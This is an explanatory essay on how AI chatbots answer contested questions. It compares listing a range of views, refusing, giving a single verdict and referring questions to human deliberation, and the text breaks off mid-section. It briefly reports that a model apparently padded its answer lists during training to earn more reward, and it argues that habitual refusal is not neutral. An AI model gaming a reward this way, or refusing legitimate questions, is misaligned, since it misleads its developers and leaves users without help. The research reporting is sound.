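# Contested questions put to an AI: laying out the range of views or referring the question to human deliberation

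## Two responses to a question on which people disagree

A contested question is one that informed, reasonable people answer differently and that no available evidence settles. Examples are whether the law should allow assisted dying and how much people alive today owe to those born a century from now. People bring such questions to AI systems, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that build the models have to decide what kind of reply to aim for. A model can give a *range of answers*, setting out the main reasonable views without choosing one. It can also make a *referral*, passing the question to people who deliberate and return a judgment.

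A student might ask a model "Should younger patients have priority for scarce donor organs?" because she is trying to form an opinion. She may end up in favour and a classmate against, and no patient is affected. A transplant programme might ask the same model the same question because it must rank its waiting list. There are too few donor kidneys for everyone who needs one, so giving a kidney to one patient leaves another waiting. The programme faces a *single decision*, one that has to be settled one way for everyone it affects, so a 25-year-old and a 68-year-old cannot each follow their own view of who should get the next kidney.

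The student's way of asking seems to be the common one, at least in politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, over one week. About 0.51 per cent of all the conversations concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01 per cent of US conversations included requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked for information that would help them reach their own conclusions, such as where a candidate stands on an issue. These are one company's figures about its own product, and they are weak evidence about institutions because a sample of consumer chats will include few transplant programmes.

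### What makes a question contested

The political philosopher John Rawls held that a liberal democratic society will always contain people whose views are reasonable and still conflict. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, adopt his term, "reasonable pluralism", and note that he deliberately left "reasonable" vague. The donor question is an example of such pluralism, because people who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about it. Some think that a 25-year-old has a stronger claim because she has lived fewer years. Others count just the years a transplant would add, and favour the young only to the extent that the young would gain more. Others think that everyone's remaining life matters equally, so medical need or waiting time should set the order. Better survival data would improve estimates of the years added, but would not settle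 whether added years are the right thing to count.

A factual question with an unpopular answer is different. Records of past transplants can show whether 30-year-olds live longer after a kidney transplant, on average, than 70-year-olds, and the answer is true however unwelcome some people find it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes a similar distinction. It calls for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics, and for several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". A lack of either kind is enough, so the donor question would still warrant several perspectives if doctors knew every patient's prospects to the month, because it would still lack moral consensus. A politically explosive topic can also have a good factual answer, in which case a list of views would mislead.

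Some questions look contested only because their terms are undefined. In the donor question, "younger" might mean patients under 18, or the younger of any two patients. "Priority" might mean a place at the front of the queue, or a tie-breaker between patients who are otherwise equal. Two people who disagree about the question may find, once they define these terms, that they both favour a tie-breaker for children. If they still disagree, the question is contested. Similarly, a model that lists views before settling on a meaning may end up listing answers to different questions.

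### The set of reasonable answers

The most widely used formal account of a range of answers comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper on how AI systems might serve people with diverse values. It starts from two definitions:

- A *correct answer* is one that someone can conclusively verify, or one with which the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree.
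- A *reasonable answer* is one with suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or one with which significant parts of the population would agree. Developers may add restrictions from above, for safety for instance.

The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its *Overton window*. Political scientists use that name for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time, and Sorensen and colleagues widen it to any question at all. In symbols:

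$$W(x) = \{\, y \in \mathcal{Y} \mid (x, y) \in \mathcal{R} \,\}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all possible answers, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of question-and-answer pairs that pass the test for reasonableness. $W(x)$ is therefore the set of all reasonable answers $y$ to $x$. A response is *Overton-pluralistic* if it contains every answer in $W(x)$, either separately or combined in one text. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it gives such responses to the questions people ask it.

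For the donor question, $W(x)$ might hold four answers: the young come first because they have lived less; the young come first only where they would gain more years; age should not count; children come first, but age makes no difference among adults. A reply that argues well for only one of these is reasonable but not Overton-pluralistic. A reply also fails if it includes an answer outside the window, such as putting the members of one church first. A reply that offers only a cautious compromise, such as "age should count a little", fails too, because a compromise is one more position and leaves the others out. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate language models, cites measurements that support this: models that covered more of the window tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

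Read literally, the definition of a reasonable answer admits a false belief to the window if a significant part of the population holds it, and many false beliefs have that much support. Sorensen and colleagues introduce the window for questions with no single established correct answer, so the sensible reading is to look for a correct answer first and build the window only if there is none. Someone must still decide which answers belong in it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest collecting answers through a survey, grouping those that mean much the same, and polling further with a minimum level of support. A threshold of 5 per cent would give a different window from one of 20 per cent, and there is no formula for choosing between them. They also warn of false balance, in which weak and strong positions appear as equals, and suggest that a model's output could include how much support each answer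 has, though they add that models in 2024 did this poorly.

Researchers use *coverage* to mean the share of the window's distinct viewpoints that a response represents, and they can train models to increase it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a model using a program that compares how similar viewpoints are in meaning.

Sorensen and colleagues define two other forms of pluralism. A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies, so the student could ask it to make the case as a utilitarian would. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so if 60 per cent of a country favoured the young, about 60 per cent of the model's replies would too.

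The distributional form helps the student less than it may appear to. Across a thousand conversations the views come out in the right proportions, but each student sees only one reply, and if it is short, she gets a single verdict chosen at random. Varied answers also aren't always better, since Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model whose answers cluster tightly is working properly when the population itself agrees. Little of the research they surveyed concerns the full range of views. They sorted 29 papers by the form of pluralism studied and by whose opinions set the standard, which gave 38 entries because some papers counted more than once. Only four entries fell under Overton pluralism, compared with 16 under the steerable form and 18 under the distributional form.

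### Who receives a referred question

"Leave it to humans" can mean many things, depending partly on who receives the question. It may go to ordinary citizens chosen by lottery. They may sit as a *representative assembly*, which learns about the question, discusses it and makes recommendations, or take part in a *deliberative poll*, which records their opinions before and after discussion. The question may instead go to *expert review* by people with relevant knowledge or office, such as hospital ethics committees or the Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over social media content. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, whose writer has spent four years on the Board, describes the job as adjudicating how platforms such as Facebook and Instagram can meet their human rights obligations. Or the question may go to one accountable official, who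 has to give reasons and take the blame.

The closest published design to a transplant waiting list is of this last type. *AllotNet* (2026) proposes a model that ranks applicants for humanitarian aid. The system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own", and a person can veto any decision and ask for the reasons behind it. This rule is a design principle, and the paper validated its model on a synthetic population, so it cannot show that the human reviewers decide well. The paper acknowledges this limit and does not treat human oversight as a guarantee.

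Referrals also differ in whether the result is binding. A transplant programme might promise in advance to adopt whatever its ethics committee decides, or it might ask a citizens' assembly for advice and keep the right to ignore it. Advice is easier to obtain because nobody has to give up power to get it, but the programme still has to make the decision itself.

Referrals also differ in scope. An AI system can refer a single case, such as whether tonight's kidney should go to the 25-year-old or the 68-year-old, or a general question, such as how much age should count in the ranking. It could apply the answer to the general question to thousands of patients without asking again. *AllotNet* has people decide both kinds of question. They veto individual decisions and set the weights the system uses to rank everyone. Case-by-case referral lets reviewers notice what a general rule would miss,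 but it requires them to be available whenever a kidney is.

These choices combine freely. An assembly can issue advice about a general rule, and an official can give a binding decision on one patient.

Sorensen and colleagues describe something else that has the look of a referral, which they call a jury. A developer picks a population to represent, perhaps a cross-section of a country or a set of experts, and builds a statistical model of how each member would rate a given reply. A *welfare function* then combines the ratings into one score. One family of such functions fixes the score $w_\alpha$ by the equation

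$$w_\alpha^{\,1-\alpha} = \frac{j_1^{\,1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{\,1-\alpha}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of jurors, $j_1$ to $j_n$ are their ratings, and $\alpha$ says how strongly the score should protect the least satisfied juror. (At $\alpha = 1$ both sides equal 1 whatever the ratings are, so the geometric mean takes the equation's place.) Suppose that three jurors rate "youngest first" at 9, 9 and 2, and "longest wait first" at 6, 6 and 6. With $\alpha = 0$ the score is the plain average and "youngest first" wins, by 6.7 to 6. With $\alpha = 1$ "longest wait first" wins, by 6 to about 5.5, and as $\alpha$ grows its lead widens, until only the lowest rating counts. The choice of $\alpha$ is thus a contested question in its own right. More to the point, nobody in this procedure has heard an argument or changed their mind. The result is a verdict that a machine has computed from estimated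 opinions, and it is not a referral in the sense used here, though it may be a useful way to train a model.

### A single verdict or a refusal

A model could also just answer, and the transplant programme would have its rule within seconds. Sorensen and colleagues object that the choice among reasonable answers may be idiosyncratic or biased, and that models often give confident but inconsistent advice that sways the people who read it. Another objection concerns responsibility. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people saw AI as a poor fit for moral decisions and wanted someone they could question and hold responsible when something went wrong. The studies it cites date from 2014 to 2022, so attitudes may have changed, and they concern what people will accept rather than whether the verdict is a good one.

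A response can present the values on each side of a question and still give a verdict. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave models clinical dilemmas and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the values on each side. Average coverage was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, but each response ended in a single recommendation. The paper counts this as Overton pluralism, which stretches the original definition, because that definition contrasts an Overton-pluralistic response with the choice of a single answer. A patient who reads such a reply learns the case for the other option, but the model's recommendation may well overshadow it.

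Fisher and colleagues define refusal as returning nothing, written $M(x) = \emptyset$ (the empty set). They distinguish it from *avoidance*, in which the model gives a related reply that does not answer the question, such as the number of people now waiting for a kidney. In their judgment, refusal offers safety, clarity and fairness but not usefulness or respect for the user's control, while a full set of reasonable views offers usefulness, fairness and user control but not safety or clarity. They also assessed existing models. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that, across nine models and 7,314 political queries, refusals scored 100 per cent on safety and poorly on usefulness, while presenting all reasonable views was fair but risked overloading the reader.

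Refusal is not neutral, because taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger, as Fisher and colleagues argue. In the transplant programme's case, a refusal would leave the existing ranking in force. OpenAI also opposed habitual refusal when it announced a revision of the document that governs its models' behaviour. Its principle is that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", and it encourages its models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting any particular agenda.

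| Response | What comes back | The student | The transplant programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | One answer, at once | Has an opinion to adopt or resist | Has a rule that the model chose |
| Refusal | Nothing | Must look elsewhere | Keeps its old ranking |
| Range of answers | A set of views, at once | Can compare them and choose | Still has no ranking |
| Referral | A human judgment, later | Waits for a ruling she may not need | Has a rule or advice once the ruling arrives |

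While a referral is pending, the model still has to say or do something, and this *interim answer* may be a range of views. That would be enough for the student, but the programme could not rely on it for long, because kidneys keep arriving and each one requires a decision.

The wording of the question alone doesn't show whether it came from the student or the transplant programme. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and choose its reply as a policy for all of them. Almost all the people who send the donor question will be closer to the student, so the policy will tend towards giving a range of answers. If the transplant programme is among them, it gets a fair summary of a debate it probably knew already and still has to decide how to order its list.

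## What a range of answers gives the person who asked

A range of answers helps the student with the donor question only if it includes the views she needs to consider. If the reply leaves out the view she would have found most convincing, she can't weigh it and probably won't notice that it is missing. Researchers have mostly worked on getting models to produce fuller ranges and on checking whether they do. They seem to know much less about what readers do with a range.

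### Getting a model to write a range

The easiest way to get a range of answers is for the user, or the developer in a standing instruction, to tell the model to cover several perspectives. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) reports that such prompts did not consistently improve the range of values that responses covered, and that they often produced a rigid template opening with "On one hand".

In the paper's own method, several smaller models, each trained on text from a different community, comment on the question, and another model merges their comments into one reply. Coverage of values rose by as much as 50.3 per cent. The weak point is the choice of communities. Wu and Bodhwani point out that reweighting at the end cannot bring back a group that none of the component models represents. Running several models for every question is also slower than running one.

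### Counting the views in a response

To say that one range is fuller than another, someone has to count the views in it. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a test for this called OvertonBench. They treat a viewpoint as covered if the people who hold it feel that the response represents them. The coverage of a model $M$ on a question $x$ is then

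$$\text{Coverage}(M, x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|} \sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\}$$

where $|W(x)|$ is the number of viewpoints in the Overton window, and the term in the sum is 1 if the response $M(x)$ covers viewpoint $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions in the test. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it, so that leaving out a very rare view costs little.

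One question was whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Participants' views fell into six groups, and OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of them. One view, held by about 61 per cent of participants, was that stricter laws would reduce violence. The other, held by about 5 per cent, accepted some regulation while affirming gun rights. The model's unweighted score was 2/6, or 0.33. Its weighted score was about 0.66, because about two-thirds of participants held one of those two views. The other seven models in the study covered none of the six.

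The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, in a sample meant to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. There were 60 questions. Fifteen were political, and the other 45 covered values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant took three questions and did three things for each:

- They wrote a short statement of their own view.
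- They read responses from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how far each one represented their perspective.
- They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

Participants' votes determined which viewpoints counted as distinct, because an algorithm grouped people who voted alike. The groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion, since people approved of 85 per cent of the statements by others in their own group and 49 per cent of those from outside it. A response covers a group's viewpoint if the group's members give it an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented".

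| | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| One viewpoint per question (the largest, in the weighted column) | 0.169 | 0.524 |
| The eight models individually | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 to 0.53 |
| The eight models on average | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |
| Every viewpoint | 1 | 1 |

On a question with eight viewpoints, a response that scores 0.39 covers about three. The pooled figure counts a view as covered if any of the eight responses covers it, so a student who read all eight responses would still miss nearly a third of the views. In the weighted column, only DeepSeek V3 (0.530) scored higher than a response that represents just the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in large groups, because people who share a view don't always agree on whether a response represents it.

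DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the rest, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the rest.

### How much the scores mean

The sample was American and English-speaking, and the eight models date from 2025 or earlier. The groups are small. With 1,208 people answering three questions each, about 60 people answered each question, so the 5 per cent who held the mixed view on guns were about three people. Opinions on firing government workers split into 19 groups, averaging roughly three people each. The unweighted score counts each group as a full viewpoint, even if the group is a single respondent with an unusual voting record.

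The threshold for counting a group is also high. A group whose average rating is 3.9 adds nothing to the score, so a reply that gives each of six views one fair sentence might score zero. People with firm opinions may also give low ratings to any reply that argues the other side well, in which case any writer, human or AI, may be unable to score 1. Participants rated only model outputs, so the 0.39 can't be compared with a careful human writer's score.

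*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* reports an average of 0.86 for clinical dilemmas, but it uses an easier version of the same score. Each dilemma had only two sides, a program judged the answers, and an answer only had to mention a consideration, which is much easier than making the people who hold a view feel represented.

Mundada, Surana and colleagues take their viewpoints from existing discussions in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), the method extracts single opinions from a discussion, groups similar ones, and has a model judge which groups a response expresses. This avoids the cost of a new survey but leaves out people who don't join such discussions.

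*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) distinguishes single points from perspectives, which it treats as typical combinations of points. A reply to the donor question could mention years lived, years gained, medical need and waiting time without stating any position that a person actually holds, because a position puts some of these ahead of others.

### Coverage and neutrality

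The political questions come from an earlier dataset, Model Slant, in which people compared responses for political bias. Seven models and 15 questions appear in both studies. Across those models, the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was -0.41, so models that covered more views tended to strike people as more slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a model can look neutral by giving one bland, centrist answer that leaves out minority views, while a model that states several views plainly gives readers more to object to.

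That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because a correlation of this size among seven models could easily arise by chance. The result does show that a model can have a low slant score without giving the full range of views, so a developer who wants both has to test for each separately.

### Newer models and automatic judges

Surveying over a thousand people for each new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried using a model as the judge. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and some of that participant's ratings of other responses, and had it predict how the participant would rate a new one. They then used these predictions to score three newer models on the 15 political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of all eleven models. o4-mini still had the highest score, 0.362.

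The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human scores and the judge's scores, which probably overstates how closely the judge matches people. The researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time and kept those of the other seven, so most of each ranking had little room to change. Ranking all eight models by the judge's published scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Most of this disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people scored at 0.226 and the judge at 0.329. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. An error of 0.1 is large when the human scores on these questions run only from 0.22 to 0.36, so the scores for the three newer models are weak evidence of progress or decline.

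*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* reports a more recent score of 0.441 for GPT-5.4, which was explicitly instructed to give several perspectives. The paper used an adjusted version of OvertonBench and a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the test, the instruction and the judge all differ, the increase from 0.39 to 0.441 is not evidence of improvement.

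### Training a model to cover more

The same paper describes a way to make a model give a range without an instruction. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The starting point is a large dataset of social situations, each with a list of at least five distinct perspectives. Training then repeats a short cycle:

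1. The model writes several responses to the same question. Each response lists its perspectives and then summarises them in ordinary prose.
2. A program compares the listed perspectives with the reference list and finds the pairs that are close in meaning.
3. Each response gets a score, and training shifts the model towards the responses that scored above the average for their group.

A vague sentence like "everyone deserves a fair chance" resembles many different views, so in step 2 the program accepts a pair only if each perspective is the other's best match and their similarity passes a threshold. It then removes both from the pool so that one sentence can't earn credit for several views.

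The score for a response is

$$S = w_C\, C + w_U\, U + L$$

Here $C$ (coverage) is the share of reference perspectives that the response matches, $U$ (uniqueness) is the share of the response's own perspectives that are distinct, and $L$ is a reward for using the right layout. The weights $w_C$ and $w_U$ cap coverage at 1.5 points and uniqueness at 0.3, and layout adds at most 0.2.

Uniqueness has a small weight but a large effect. When the researchers removed it, responses kept growing longer during training, apparently because the model was padding its lists to get more matches. When they gave it as much weight as coverage, coverage fell sharply.

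On test questions from the same dataset, a small model with three billion parameters passed the coverage test 78.9 per cent of the time after training, compared with 31.5 per cent when it was only instructed to give several perspectives. GPT-5.4 with such an instruction passed 52.4 per cent of the time. On the adjusted OvertonBench, the small model improved much less, from 0.326 to 0.359, and stayed well below GPT-5.4, so part of what it learned was probably the style of the training data.

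Another model generated the reference perspectives in the training data, and people then reviewed them. The paper acknowledges that these perspectives may lean towards the values of majority groups. A model trained to match them may also omit any views they leave out.

### Views that nobody holds

A model can raise its coverage by listing more and more answers, some of which nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore argue that coverage needs a second measure, which they call validity. Let $\mathcal{O}_H$ be the set of views that people support and $\mathcal{O}_M$ the set of views in the model's response. Then

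$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|\mathcal{O}_M \cap \mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|\mathcal{O}_M \cap \mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_M|}$$

Coverage is the number of views that appear in both sets divided by the number that people support. Validity divides the same number by how many views the model listed. Suppose the window for the donor question has four answers, and a reply gives all four along with four invented ones that no one would defend, such as ranking patients by height. Its coverage is 1 and its validity is 0.5. The student has all four real answers, but she has to pick them out from the invented ones, and she may think the debate is stranger than it is.

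The reinforcement-learning reward has no term for validity, so a response with five genuine perspectives and five invented ones could earn the maximum reward if all ten were distinct. OvertonBench doesn't directly penalise invented views either, though a reply full of them might make participants feel less well represented.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring validity. Before US federal agencies finalise a regulation, they publish a proposal and invite public comments. The researchers collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026, then asked models how proposed rules should change and checked whether real commenters had made the same points. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched. The models criticised proposals in general terms, without the citations and first-hand experience that people brought.

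Feedback from most of the models matched that of government commenters most closely, sharing up to 68 per cent of their claims, and that of labour unions least, sharing as little as 26 per cent. Telling a model to take on a persona didn't correct this imbalance.

The low match rate is worrying for a range of answers because readers tend to assume that people hold the views on a list. It doesn't prove that the other 70 to 82 per cent of the feedback was bad, since the people who comment on regulations choose to do so, and a model might make a sensible point that none of them thought of.

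Both measures depend on which views somebody chooses to include in the reference set. Better statistics won't settle that choice, because it is partly a question of authority.

### The objection from false balance

The most common complaint about ranges is false balance. A reader who knows nothing about a debate may assume that four views have equal standing because their bullet points are the same length. An unweighted coverage score arguably encourages this, since a model gets as much credit for covering a view that three people hold as for covering one that 36 hold.

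It helps to list views only when a question really is contested. The model can then also give the level of support for each view, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest. On gun control, for example, it could report that about 61 per cent of one sample of Americans wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and that about 5 per cent took the mixed position.

This reply is good, but it has drawbacks. "Support" can mean the number of people who hold a view or the strength of the evidence for it, which can differ. A position with few followers might have suggestive evidence behind it, which is enough to include it in the range, and a bare percentage would understate its case. On a moral question, a percentage may also push readers towards the majority, though a view's popularity is at best weak evidence that it's right. Support also varies between populations, so an American figure could mislead a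 student in India. And the figure has to be accurate, because a made-up percentage is arguably worse than none.

It seems best for a model to describe a view's support in words when it lacks a good survey ("a minority view, though some specialists defend it"), and to say whose opinions the numbers reflect when it has them. It should also give the reasons for each view, so that the reader can judge by more than popularity.

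### The rules that developers publish

Developers have said publicly when their models should give a range of views. Anthropic wants its models to do so where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, but it also requires factual accuracy, which guards against false balance on settled questions. OpenAI's principle that no idea is off limits is mainly about refusal, though the company also wants its models to avoid promoting an agenda. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that when Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it wanted the model to articulate "both sides of a contentious issue".

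These rules leave a lot to interpretation. "Both sides" suits a question with two answers, but participants in OvertonBench split into an average of 9.6 groups on the political questions. A model could follow Meta's rule exactly and still miss most of those groups' views. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly lower than the older Llama 3.3 on both sets of questions, but the differences in coverage were too small to show much about Meta's efforts.

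OpenAI's aim may conflict with coverage if people do see fuller responses as more slanted. A developer that trains its model to avoid complaints about bias could end up with the bland centrist answer. The benchmark can't show whether Anthropic's current constitution works, because the Claude model in the study came out before Anthropic published that constitution.

### What happens to the reader

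A model that doesn't give a range of answers may argue from one moral framework, and Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and the other from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more, alone.

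The researchers measured each person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately, so that one could rise without the other falling. People who talked to the deontological chatbot became more deontological and stayed about as utilitarian as before, and the reverse was true of people who talked to the utilitarian chatbot. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, both large differences by the usual standards of psychology. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the changes carried over to people's evaluations of social and political policies.

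One reason for caution is that participants saw the same dilemmas all three times, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. The researchers chose the two-week gap to limit this, but it is hard to rule out. Participants also discussed 20 dilemmas in a row with a chatbot that never changed its framework, which is much more intense exposure than most users get.

Each participant in the first experiment talked to one of two chatbots, neither of which set out both frameworks. The experiment therefore shows that a one-sided chatbot can change people's views, which is a reason to avoid one-sidedness on contested questions, but it didn't test whether a range of views would change them too. A range might shift readers towards whichever view comes first or is best written.

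Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, ask what a tool for moral disagreement should achieve. They focus on polarising topics such as abortion and immigration, where people's positions are tied to their identity and there may be no principled middle ground. In several earlier studies, researchers used chatbots to move people toward the middle of an opinion scale and counted this as success. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues object that the scale doesn't show why someone moved. A person who goes from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, grown tired, or deferred to a confident-sounding chatbot.

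Their alternative is a prototype called CONSIDER, in which a model argues for the view opposed to the user's. They take the rationale from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that people gain from engaging with an opposing view in any of three cases. The view may be true, it may be false but contain part of the truth that the usual opinion lacks, or it may be wholly false, in which case answering it still helps people better understand why they believe what they do. People can gain any of these benefits without changing their minds.

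A list of views and an opponent probably suit different people. The student has no settled opinion for CONSIDER to oppose yet, but a list shows her the options. Her classmate has already decided that age shouldn't count, and he might skim past the other views on a list but would find it harder to skim past an argument against his own. The drawback of an opponent is that it argues one side, and Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that this could move people for reasons other than the quality of the argument. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues make a mainly philosophical case for CONSIDER, and it would take experiments with users to find out whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values.

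Mill's argument also suggests a better way to test whether a range of views helps readers. Opinion change is a poor measure, because a reader who keeps her original view may still have gained a lot. OvertonBench has a different gap, because it asked participants whether a response represented their own view but not whether it helped them understand anyone else's. A more useful experiment would give some people a range and others a single answer, ask each person to explain a view they reject, and have people who hold that view grade the explanation.

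## What deliberation and expert review produce

If the transplant programme refers the donor question, the result depends on who receives it. A deliberative poll produces percentages, a citizens' jury produces recommendations, and a hospital ethics committee produces advice on a patient or a policy. The programme could use only some of these to decide how to order its list.

### A deliberative poll, step by step

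The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what a representative group of the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. A large recent example is the Community Forum that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, held with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. It asked what principles should guide AI chatbots in their dealings with users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the procedure:

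1. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about a third said they would be interested in joining an online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which would answer the surveys without discussing anything.
2. Both groups took a first poll.
3. Participants received briefing materials on 38 policy proposals, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee vetted the materials.
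4. Participants met by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, nudged people who hadn't spoken, intervened when someone was uncivil, and moved the group through the proposals.
5. Each group agreed on questions for experts with competing views, who answered them in sessions for all the groups.
6. Both groups took a second poll.

The result is the percentage of participants who held each opinion before and after the discussion. Nobody has to write a recommendation or agree with the rest of their group. Unchanged opinions also count as findings, because people kept them after hearing the arguments against them.

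The sample is less random than the name suggests. YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to take surveys, and only 39 per cent of those invited, 1,545 people, took part. Weighting can correct for age, gender and education, but probably not for willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The control group had a much easier task, and 74 per cent of its members finished. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways other than whether they deliberated.

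The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose by 7.4 percentage points in Brazil and by between 15.6 and 20.5 points in the other three countries. But even after the weekend, fewer than half the participants in each country, and only 37.3 per cent in the United States, picked an accurate definition of how chatbots work. Some of the considered opinion that deliberative polls measure will therefore still rest on a poor understanding of the subject.

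### Juries and ethics committees

A citizens' jury is usually much smaller than a deliberative poll, and its members produce something together. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes one with about 20 residents of Brussels. The jury considered how an AI system should share out electricity during a brownout, which resembles the transplant programme's problem because there isn't enough for everyone.

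A jury begins with a *charge*, a question that defines what it should produce. The Brussels jurors learned about the subject from expert witnesses, discussed it with facilitators, and then drafted their conclusions together. They produced ranked lists of households and of values, along with conditions for upholding those values. An engineer could build much of this into the system directly, but would have to interpret a poll's percentages first.

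A jury's small size makes it a weaker guide to public opinion. The researchers also surveyed the jurors before and after, but in a group of 20, a result moves by 15 percentage points if three people change their minds.

Citizens' juries suit questions on which someone must make a choice, values conflict, and there is no clear right answer. The donor question meets these conditions, as do many ordinary problems of government. An OECD database listed 733 citizens' juries and similar processes up to 2023, on subjects including health services and water tariffs.

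A hospital ethics committee typically includes doctors and nurses, often with an ethicist, a lawyer or a chaplain, and sometimes a member of the public. It usually considers a single case, such as whether to continue treating an unconscious patient whose children disagree about what he would have wanted. It makes a recommendation and gives reasons, but the treating doctor can often decline to follow the recommendation. The committee may also help write hospital policy.

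In a poll or a jury, experts answer questions and citizens make the judgment, while on a committee the experts make it themselves. Having experts decide helps when the answer depends on medical detail, such as whether a 68-year-old would survive the operation. It helps less in deciding how much age should count, because a surgeon has no special expertise in that. A committee doesn't normally poll its members before and after a meeting, so outsiders can't tell whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

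### What conversations with a chatbot do instead

Deliberation gives people information and arguments, and a chatbot can supply both. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests whether talking to a chatbot changes opinions in the same way as a deliberative poll does.

The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four earlier polls. One was the US part of Meta's 2023 forum, and the other three were from the America in One Room series, on taxes and benefits (2019), climate and energy (2021), and democratic reform (2022). The researchers already knew how average opinion on each proposal had moved after people deliberated.

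They then recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants gave their views on the proposals within their topic, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after talking to the model. Three-quarters were supposed to discuss the topic. The rest, the control group, talked about travel, so that the researchers could see whether using a chatbot by itself changed people's answers.

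On average, the policy conversations lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages. About 44 per cent said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 points on the proposals from Meta's forum. Some of this movement is noise, since people rarely give exactly the same ratings twice.

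The main finding is that support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after conversations with the models as it did in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for both the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and the Meta proposals (p = 0.01). An association this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the p-values don't measure how closely the shifts matched. The control group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so the association seems to depend on discussing the policy.

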